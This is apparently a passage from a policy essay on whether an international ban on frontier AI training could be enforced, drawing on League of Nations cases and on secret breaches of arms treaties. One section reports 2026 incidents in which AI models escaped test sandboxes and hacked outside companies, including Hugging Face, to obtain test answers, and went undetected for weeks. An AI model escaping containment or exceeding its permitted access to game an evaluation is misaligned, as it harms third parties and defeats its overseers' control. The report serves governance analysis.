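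The second figure looks weaker if we count the people who didn't answer. The Spectator (1935) reported a final count of 6,784,000 in favour of military measures and 2,351,000 against. About 2.3 million voters skipped the question, so only 59% of all voters said yes, and they were less than a quarter of the 30 million people who could have voted. The organisers told the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that the majority for military sanctions was three to one. When an MP repeated this in the Commons, Baldwin replied that some 6¾ million of about 11½ million voters had said yes (Hansard, 1935).

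Voting in the Ballot began before the clash at Walwal and ended before the invasion, so it was not a response to Abyssinia's suffering. The question on aggression named neither an attacker nor a victim. The organisers supported the League, so people who disliked the League may have ignored the form. Still, millions approved of punishing an aggressor before they knew who it would be. New Histories (2011) describes the results as a major weapon in the contest between Baldwin's government and the opposition parties.

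Public anger on behalf of a particular victim could bring down a minister. In December 1935 the British and French governments drew up a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. After the plan leaked to the press, protests forced the British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, to resign. But the protesters did not get oil added to the sanctions, and Abyssinia fell five months later. China had even less help. Its appeals led to an inquiry, a favourable verdict and a refusal to recognise Manchukuo, but Japan kept the territory.

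### An accuser with secret evidence

An accuser's self-interest need not ruin a complaint if others can check it. China had an interest in accusing Japan, but foreign consuls could check for themselves that Japanese troops held Mukden. Few governments could check an American claim that a forbidden model was being trained in a particular building in China, or a similar Chinese claim about a building in Nevada. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six kinds of check on AI development and note that one country may be able to carry it out alone, but third parties find the results hard to verify.

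The accuser could publish its evidence, but it might lose its source by doing so. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for this reason. They develop the idea in a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, which compares the "incrimination benefits" the accuser gains when others believe it and act with the "adaptation costs" it suffers when the accused learns how it was being watched and changes its behaviour. A government faces a dilemma only if both are large.

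In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising the evidence would help other countries to act, but they kept it to themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, President Kennedy published photographs of the Soviet missiles and won support at home and abroad. In March 1963 the CIA complained in a memorandum that after all these disclosures "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

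Disclosing evidence of a covert AI project could make further detection much harder. If an American official revealed that a site's cooling plant had led to its discovery, the next site would have better-disguised cooling. If the evidence came from an employee, and only thirty people knew about the project, almost any detail would help the security service find the informant.

Governments often try to avoid the dilemma by announcing their conclusion without saying how they reached it. Carnegie and Carson argue that investigators cannot do much with a bare conclusion, and that other governments suspect the accuser of manipulating them. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes an American accusation that lacked details and drew public complaints from allies, including Germany and Japan.

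Showing the evidence only to close allies does not solve the problem either, because the accuser usually needs votes from more governments than it trusts with the evidence. Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, a short-notice inspection would need eight of the council's 15 votes. An accuser that shared its raw intelligence with two allies might count on three votes, including its own, but it would need five more from governments that had seen only its conclusion.

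### A vault for other people's secrets

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A member hands over sensitive evidence, the organisation's experts test it, and only the findings are published. This works only if the staff can protect the evidence and other governments trust them to judge it fairly.

A study of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, found that when the agency improved its protection of intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but warns that it creates risks for intelligence agencies and inspectors.

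An AI agency would find this harder than the IAEA did. The IAEA had decades to build its reputation, whereas an AI agency might face its first serious accusation within a year or two. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the MIRI draft's council. If both could read what either submitted, an American agency that submitted evidence against China would be disclosing it to China. The technical body would need staff whom both governments trusted to keep each side's secrets from the other.

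Even that might not be enough. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The organisation could tolerate this because most countries still could not get in. In a dispute over covert AI development, the accused would be one of the states best able to do so.

A vault also leaves the informed government free to choose which violations it reports. It might report a rival's project but not a friend's, or even report neither. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken an agreement, because members learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. An American president who wanted to preserve the AI agreement might therefore prefer to raise a small Chinese violation in private, since Congress could treat public disclosure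 as a reason to resume the race.

### After a false accusation

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons and of trying to build nuclear ones. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case to the United Nations Security Council. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles. An Iraqi defector in Germany had invented the story about the laboratories.

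Powell had disclosed far more than a bare conclusion, and the accusation was still false. His audience could see the photographs but had no independent way to tell what was inside the buildings. The IAEA was able to examine for itself the documents it received about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and on 7 March its director told the Council that they were not authentic. This supports Carnegie and Carson's case for expert vetting, but the United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks.

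The false claims about Iraq made later accusations less persuasive. In August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the British government published an intelligence assessment that blamed the Syrian government. David Cameron, the prime minister, told the Commons that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. MPs rejected his motion on military action by 285 votes to 272, partly because many doubted that air strikes would help. The following month, United Nations inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used the nerve agent sarin.

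One false accusation could make other governments much less likely to believe the next. Suppose they think there is a 15% chance that a suspected site is hiding a forbidden project, and that the accuser would denounce 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. An accusation then raises their estimate to 76%. If a false accusation leads them to think the accuser would denounce 30% of innocent sites, a new accusation raises their estimate from 15% to only 35%. They would then think the site was probably innocent even if the accuser was right.

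### If everyone is threatened, who speaks up?

Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every country, so any country could bring the complaint, not only the developer's rival. Brazil or Switzerland would have as much right to object as the United States.

This is legally correct, since the treaty could give every party the right to complain, as Article 11 did. But a government that complained would face any retaliation alone. A country that accused China might lose export orders, and one that accused the United States might lose military protection. If the complaint succeeded, every other country would be safer too, including those that had kept quiet. Economists call this a free-rider problem. The League had a version of it in 1935, when Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to apply sanctions because of their ties with Italy.

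Game theorists have a simple model of the situation, the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* states gains *b* if at least one of them complains, and a state that complains pays a cost *c*. If all the states are alike and decide independently, the chance that nobody complains is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of complaining is 30% of the benefit of success, two states would both stay silent 9% of the time, while fifty states would all stay silent 29% of the time, because each has more reason to expect another to act.

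States differ, and the one with the most at stake and the least to fear from retaliation would usually complain first. In a dispute over frontier AI, that is the other great power. If other states free-ride by leaving the complaint to it, the accusation would come from the government whose word they have the most reason to doubt.

Under the same formula, somebody would almost certainly complain if governments believed that a project might kill their whole population, because *b* would be so large that the cost of complaining hardly mattered. But this works only if governments feel the danger as their own, which is difficult when the risk is distant.

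Suppose a country of ten million people thinks a covert project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that its complaint has a 5% chance of stopping the project. On average, complaining would save 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5,000 lives. Fewer than 200 men died at Walwal, yet the clash reached the League within days. Those victims were identifiable, their government wanted an apology, and more fighting was an obvious risk. The 5,000 lives are an average across one very large disaster and many outcomes in which nothing happens. A minister could always wait for better evidence, while exporters who would suffer from a quarrel with China would object the same day.

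### The companies that AI models broke into

AI produced identifiable victims in 2026, well before any catastrophe. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

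Hugging Face raised the alarm, as China had in 1931, and it had a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff learned of this breakout only from the victim's disclosure. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the agents had first got onto the internet on 26 May, 51 days before that disclosure. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

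Other victims did not know they had anything to complain about. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and Willison (2026) notes that Google later confirmed three.

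Anthropic, the offender, also changed its account. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

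Politicians reacted within weeks. On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. A week later 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, as The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported, and House Democrats asked the Speaker for public hearings with the companies' chief executives. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the European Commission's AI Office also demanded details from both companies.

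OpenAI replied to the lawmakers on 31 August but did not release the logs they had asked for. Casar called the answer "insufficient" and was still asking how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. MeriTalk reported that President Trump and his senior aides had largely dismissed the dangers of AI. The companies themselves made the most concrete changes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI added monitoring that raises the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20%, though it denied that this was a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

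The break-ins suggest a real injury gets attention quickly, even when the damage is modest. They also suggest a victim may forgive the injury. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI gave his company access to models with fewer restrictions.

A covert project could expose itself in the same way if its model escaped and attacked a foreign company. But the government behind it would be unlikely to confess after five days, so the victim might have logs of the attack without knowing who was responsible. The complaint would also come too late to stop the dangerous model from being trained.

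## Do states agree that the act is wrong?

Almost every government of the 1930s had agreed on paper that conquest was wrong. Japan and Italy argued that the rule did not protect the countries they were attacking, rather than claiming a right to conquest. States have not yet agreed on such a rule for frontier AI. This difference is limited, though, because the rule against conquest was still new when Japan broke it and permitted much of what empires did.

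### What Japan and Italy had signed

Japan broke three treaties in Manchuria. Article 10 of the Covenant protected China's territory. Japan had also agreed to respect China's sovereignty, independence and "territorial and administrative integrity" in the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, and had renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. Italy had also signed all three treaties, but only the Covenant and the Pact protected Abyssinia.

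Japan's promise to respect China was part of a larger bargain. *Dokumente zur Anwendung des Kelloggpaktes, insbesondere im chinesisch-japanischen Streitfall* (1933), a German collection of documents on the Kellogg Pact, includes a letter Stimson wrote in February 1932. In it he recalled that the United States had given up its lead in building battleships and agreed not to fortify Guam and the Philippines further, partly in return for the treaty on China.

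The Kellogg–Briand Pact went further than the Covenant, which still allowed some wars. Sixty-two states had joined by August 1932, when Stimson called war "an illegal thing". But the Pact had no penalties, and its supporters disagreed about whether it should have any. The historian James Shotwell hoped it would lead to sanctions, while the lawyer Salmon Levinson thought armed force would only hold back moral progress. The negotiators left the question out, and the US Senate approved the Pact by 85 votes to 1.

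The great powers also kept exceptions for themselves. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, exempted from the Pact anything his country did under the Monroe Doctrine, its claim to police the Western Hemisphere. The historian Stephen Wertheim points this out in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a scholarly debate about the Pact. The Covenant's exception was Article 22, which put former German and Ottoman territories, called mandates, under the rule of "advanced nations". Article 22 described their peoples as "not yet able to stand by themselves". Japan held one of the mandates, a group of Pacific islands.

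Historians disagree about how the League's mandates affected the European empires. Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, argue that the League existed to preserve the dominance of the Western victors. Susan Pedersen, whose work they dispute, thinks that public scrutiny of the mandates helped bring down those empires, although the League did not intend this. On either account, Britain and France, the League's leading members, were in an awkward position in 1931 because they were judging a conquest while ruling large empires of their own.

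### How Japan and Italy defended themselves

Japan's foreign minister, Count Uchida, used this awkwardness in a speech to parliament in August 1932. Myrup quotes him as saying that Japan's action was "essentially identical with the action that other powers have taken elsewhere". Time's *JAPAN* prints an extract in which he added, correctly, that the powers had often protected their interests in China by force without going through the League. In 1927, for example, British and American warships shelled Nanking to protect foreigners there, though Britain and the United States did not then set up a new state and garrison it.

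Uchida argued that the Kellogg–Briand Pact allowed self-defence and that the Nine-Power Treaty did not forbid Chinese people to form a separate state. In a passage that the New Zealand Herald printed in *Far East Crisis* (1932), he claimed that Manchurians had founded Manchukuo of their own free will. He also presented Manchukuo's achievements as the kind of work that Article 22 expected of an advanced nation. That same month, Viscount Kaneko, a Japanese privy councillor, wrote that Theodore Roosevelt had privately suggested a Japanese Monroe Doctrine to him in 1905.

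Lo Wen-kan, the Chinese foreign minister, replied on 28 August. He rejected the claim of self-defence and insisted China was a sovereign member of the League, not a mandate. He said Japan had defied the League, the Pact, the Nine-Power Treaty and "the public opinion of mankind". Lo had the better legal case, and the Lytton Commission soon undermined Uchida's case by finding that Manchukuo depended on Japanese troops.

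Italy challenged Abyssinia's standing more directly. On 4 September 1935 its delegate told the Council that Italy's dignity "as a civilised nation" would suffer if it had to debate with Abyssinia as an equal. According to documents published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, he argued that a League member must have a stable government, effective administration and well-defined frontiers, and that a state without them lost the Covenant's protection. In its memorandum, Italy also accused the emperor's government of taking part in slavery.

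Slavery existed in Abyssinia, whose government had promised to end it when it joined the League. But Italy had joined the Assembly's unanimous vote to admit Abyssinia. According to the newspaper report *Attitude of Italy*, Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, later argued that the Covenant's drafters had not foreseen "unworthy" members, and that some flexibility like that of the mandates would have made a solution easier. In October, Italy defended its older treaty rights in Abyssinia by observing that most colonial empires rested on similar agreements, according to the Evening Post's *Italian Memorandum* (1935).

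Few governments accepted Italy's case. When the Assembly considered the Council's finding, only Austria and Hungary joined Italy in dissenting. But Britain and France treated part of the case as reasonable. In September 1935, before the invasion, they had offered to help arrange "territorial adjustments" and to recognise a special Italian interest in Abyssinia's economy. Abyssinia accepted the wider plan as a basis for negotiation, but Italy refused it.

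Japan and Italy made an effort to argue that the rule did not apply to them, which suggests they thought other governments took it seriously. A party that broke the reference agreement would probably make a similar argument. It could use the MIRI draft's medical exception to describe a forbidden run as research, much as Uchida described an occupation as self-defence.

### How strong was the rule against conquest?

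In *The Internationalists* (2017), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the Kellogg–Briand Pact began the decline of conquest, which is much more credit than most historians give it. They collected data on more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014. In an average year before 1928, states made 1.21 conquests and took about 295,000 square kilometres. In an average year after 1948, they made 0.26 conquests and took about 15,000 square kilometres, which are falls of 79% and 95%.

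Between 1929 and 1948 both figures fell only slightly. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that other states treated most conquests in those years as illegal and that the victors of the Second World War reversed nearly all of them. They also argue that refusing recognition made conquest less profitable, because the conqueror could not easily sell what the land produced. But Britain and France recognised Italy's rule over Abyssinia in 1938, and reversing that conquest took a military defeat as well as a legal principle.

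John Mueller, a political scientist, thinks that the First World War had already turned people against war, that the Kellogg-Briand Pact merely wrote this down, and that history would have gone much the same way without it. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that Stimson cited the Pact when he refused in January 1932 to recognise Japan's gains. But his note also cited the Nine-Power Treaty's principles, so he might have found grounds for refusal without the Pact.

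Wertheim's criticism is more relevant to AI. He suggests that the great powers outlawed war partly to freeze the gains they had already made, and that this encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seize territory before it was too late. A Chinese official might similarly complain that a cap on training runs is a way to make the American lead permanent.

Some Americans have the opposite worry. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours AI arms control because it is behind, expects Americans to obey the rules and intends to cheat. Both complaints could circulate at once, and each would give a government a reason to treat the cap as a rival's trick rather than a shared rule.

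### Liking AI and wanting superintelligence

Chinese people seem much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* summarises, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so the real gap could well be smaller.

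Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in 2025, though not in China. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

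Someone can like AI products and still oppose superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted developers to wait until they could show that such AI was safe and controllable, or never to build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The 83% of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks were judging products they could already use, so neither survey measured whether Chinese people want superintelligence.

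The American majority might also shrink once people could see what they would lose from a ban. Voters in Britain's Peace Ballot answered questions about an unnamed aggressor and did not have to consider what sanctions would do to their own jobs. A cap on training would block some AI systems that people wanted, and opponents of the cap would point out which ones.

### What officials said in 2026

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

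Guterres was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where delegates wanted both wider access to AI and more control over it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

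Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Paris Call is much weaker than the reference agreement, which the United States and China would have to lead.

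China's strongest warning came in a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay is significant because Qiushi publishes what the party wants its officials to read, but it does not commit the government to anything.

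The American government has been less consistent. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company had to switch both off. The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train more powerful ones. Then in September, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

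None of these statements or measures forbids frontier training. Supporters of a ban can point to a broader coalition outside government. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) notes that Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called for a prohibition in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have asked for binding limits. Even Miotti, who runs the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

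Governments may find it easier to agree on "human control" than on a cap because the phrase doesn't specify who would have to stop doing what. Shotwell and Levinson could both support the Kellogg–Briand Pact for the same reason. If the United States and China signed the reference agreement, they would settle that question, and a violator could no longer say that it had never accepted the rule. The agreement would then be about as new as the Pact was in 1931.

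### Can a useful technology carry a prohibition?

Signing a treaty would make a large training run illegal, but would not by itself make people feel that it was wrong. Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong because a law forbids them, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. After the First World War, many people saw conquest as wrong in itself. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty allows 10²⁴ is closer to a traffic offence, at least until people believe that exceeding the limit is dangerous.

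Governments have nonetheless banned useful things that seemed harmless to their users. Chemicals called CFCs cooled refrigerators and powered spray cans, but they slowly damaged the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Richer countries helped pay for poorer ones to switch, and chemical companies could sell the replacements.

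Replacements made that ban much easier to accept. The nearest replacement for a forbidden AI model is an existing one, which the MIRI draft would let people keep using. An existing model would be good enough for someone who wants help with a letter or a computer program, but not for a patient whose disease only a stronger model could help cure.

Restricting AI could cost a country a great deal over time. If unrestricted AI added three percentage points to annual economic growth, an economy that would otherwise have stood still would be 34% larger after ten years (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A government would need to believe the danger was serious to give that up, and a promise of shared chips would not come close to making up for the lost growth.

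### The nuclear bargain and its imitators

The best-known attempt to combine restraint with shared benefits is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and required members to help one another develop it. The five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, but promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

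Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less well known and closer to the AI problem. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so the negotiators had to forbid a device that might have peaceful uses. Under the article, the nuclear powers would share any benefits with the other members without giving them the explosives. Nobody used the arrangement, because nuclear explosions turned out to be a poor way to dig. An AI agreement could copy it by letting a jointly supervised site train a medical model and share the results. Demand for that service would probably be much greater than it was for nuclear digging.

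*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out.

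Dodge and Hochberg consider Atoms for Peace a warning, arguing that it spread equipment and expertise that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. (They acknowledge in a footnote that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) India's 1974 nuclear test supports their point, since the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But Canada agreed to supply it in 1956, long before the NPT and its inspections, and India never joined the treaty. The case shows the danger of sharing technology first and inspecting later, but it is weaker evidence against a bargain that requires inspection from the start.

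The nuclear bargain fits AI badly, even with inspections. Power stations normally use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. A country can run nuclear power stations without making weapons-grade uranium. But greater ability makes an AI model both more useful and more dangerous, and no measurement separates skill in chemistry from the ability to help make poisons.

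Sharing the chips themselves would create more places to break the agreement. A regional pool of 1,000 H100s, of the general kind that delegates discussed in Barbados, could reach the MIRI cap in about a month, so inspectors would have to watch every pool. Sharing finished models would be worse because a supplier cannot recall copied weights the way it can stop deliveries of reactor fuel.

The safest method would be to keep the models in supervised data centres and let other countries use them over the internet. Those countries would depend on the owner's goodwill. Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026 how quickly Washington could cut them off, and a government that remembered this might prefer to train its own model. An international body could run the service instead, but it would need enough independence to keep serving a country that had quarrelled with the United States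 or China.

The NPT and the reference agreement differ most in who has to give something up. The NPT's sponsors had nuclear weapons and rewarded other countries for not acquiring them. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues which found that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. An earlier American plan for international control had failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. The reference agreement would have to restrain the two leaders, the United States and China. Shared benefits might persuade Brazil or Indonesia to join, but the United States and China would supply most of those benefits, so they would need another reason to stop.

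## What happened when great powers broke arms agreements in secret?

Germany secretly broke an arms agreement it had signed after the First World War, the Soviet Union did the same at least twice during the Cold War, and Russia did so in the 2000s. These breaches resemble a covert AI project more closely than the conquests of Manchuria and Abyssinia do. Other governments suspected each breach within about five years, but suspicion rarely led to a remedy. Only one of the four cases ended with the violator tearing down what it had built, and that took about a decade.

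### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and abolished its General Staff, the officers who planned its wars. It also banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. Three Allied control commissions checked whether Germany complied, and by 1924 their inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories.

*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, draws on research in captured German records to reconstruct what the German army hid. Much of it was abroad or looked civilian. From 1924 the army had an airfield at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where about 120 fighter pilots had trained by 1933. Private flying clubs kept former military pilots in practice, and a school linked to the national airline, Lufthansa, apparently trained new ones. The arms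 maker Krupp set up a dummy company in the Netherlands to work on submarines, and shipyards in Spain and Finland built prototypes. Inside Germany, soldiers practised with anti-tank guns that had wooden barrels but steel shields and sights. The British military attaché thought fitting real barrels could turn them into working weapons within hours.

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army until 1926, wanted to hide its dealings with the Soviet Union from his own government as well. In 1922 he wrote that even "the official knowledge of the German government must be entirely excluded". But leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s knew roughly what the army was doing, and some of them helped. Japan's delegate in Geneva may have given his assurances in 1931 more innocently than these ministers gave theirs to the Allies.

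By 1924 the inspectors had found that the German General Staff was operating again under other names, and in June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of thirteen violations. But inspections depended on German cooperation, and they had stopped for more than a year after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923.

The Allies withdrew the last commission on 31 January 1927, while still arguing with Germany about fortifications on its eastern border. Germany had joined the League four months earlier, and both sides wanted better relations. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who led the Allies' military committee, had announced full German compliance, but added that he "of all men best knows it is not true".

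After that the Allies relied on spies, attachés and published material. Foch's committee found evidence in newspaper reports and manufacturers' catalogues. In January 1930 the British General Staff described eight kinds of violation, and noted that the German defence ministry's telephone directory had a section headed "Generalstab". Burns and Urquidi conclude that these ordinary sources worked about as well as the inspectors had, and that Germany did not cheat more after the inspectors left. But the inspectors had made later monitoring easier by destroying most of Germany's heavy weapons, and in 1931 the army still had only 70 aircraft.

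Hitler came to power in January 1933 and late that year decided to triple the army to 300,000 men in 21 divisions. The French learned of this almost at once. On 25 October General Maurice Gamelin told the British attaché in Paris that Germany was working towards an army of 21 divisions.

France had already asked Britain, on 4 August, to check a dossier on German rearmament. The War Office agreed with about 90% of the French evidence, but the Foreign Office did not reply for months. In December the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the French that Britain's own information came from secret sources and would not prove the case in public. He also hoped the disarmament conference in Geneva would produce a treaty legalising some of the German weapons. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that a French complaint to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries",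 and France dropped the idea.

Hitler kept the expansion quiet until Germany had recovered the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, because he feared that France might occupy it. The handover took place on 1 March 1935. On 9 March he announced that Germany had an air force, and a week later he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. On 17 April the League Council condemned Germany for repudiating the treaty but imposed no penalty. On 18 June Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35% as large as its own, including submarines. The first new German submarine entered service eleven days later.

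The Allies knew enough to act but were unwilling to. Britain's reluctance fits the general point in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, that members of an arms agreement are unlikely to help enforce it against cheating that does not endanger them. In 1933 the German army worried France far more than it worried Britain.

More accurate intelligence might still have made some difference. In February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. Many French estimates counted Nazi party organisations as soldiers, and the German army itself probably had fewer than 200,000 men. An overestimate of that size makes a firm response look much more dangerous than it is. Governments that discovered a covert AI project could make the same mistake if they had to guess how many chips it had.

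### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, make or store biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people and looked like a civilian producer of vaccines and drugs. Some of its institutes did make medicines. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the institutes.

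In early April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in March 1980, but anthrax also occurs naturally, and American investigators could not visit the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, thought for years that the official account was plausible.

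In the early 1980s the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to make the case persuaded many friendly governments that they could not trust the United States to get its evidence right.

Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the late discovery on the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification and its reliance on members' own reports.

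The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. The Soviets denied the programme and, in January 1991, gave guided tours of a few sites. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Meselson was at last able to take a team to Sverdlovsk, which found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit more sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the military laboratories stayed closed to them.

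The United States had been willing to accuse the Soviet Union since 1980, but for most of this period it lacked the proof to convince people who had an innocent explanation. Once Pasechnik had supplied the evidence, diplomacy became the obstacle, because London and Washington valued their relations with Gorbachev and did not press him in public.

If a covert AI project had an accident, outsiders could be in the same position as American officials after Sverdlovsk. They might see the damage, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, while the government responsible gave an innocent explanation that only an insider could disprove.

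### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defences against missiles. Each could have large radars to warn of an attack, but new ones had to be at the edge of its territory and face outwards. A radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, so a radar's position was a simple test of whether a state was preparing a forbidden defence.

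The Soviet Union needed a warning radar to cover its north-east. Building at a lawful site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have meant terrible weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the military's General Staff chose a site near Krasnoyarsk, more than 450 miles from the nearest border. The building was too large to hide, and officials prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon calls the story "not entirely false".

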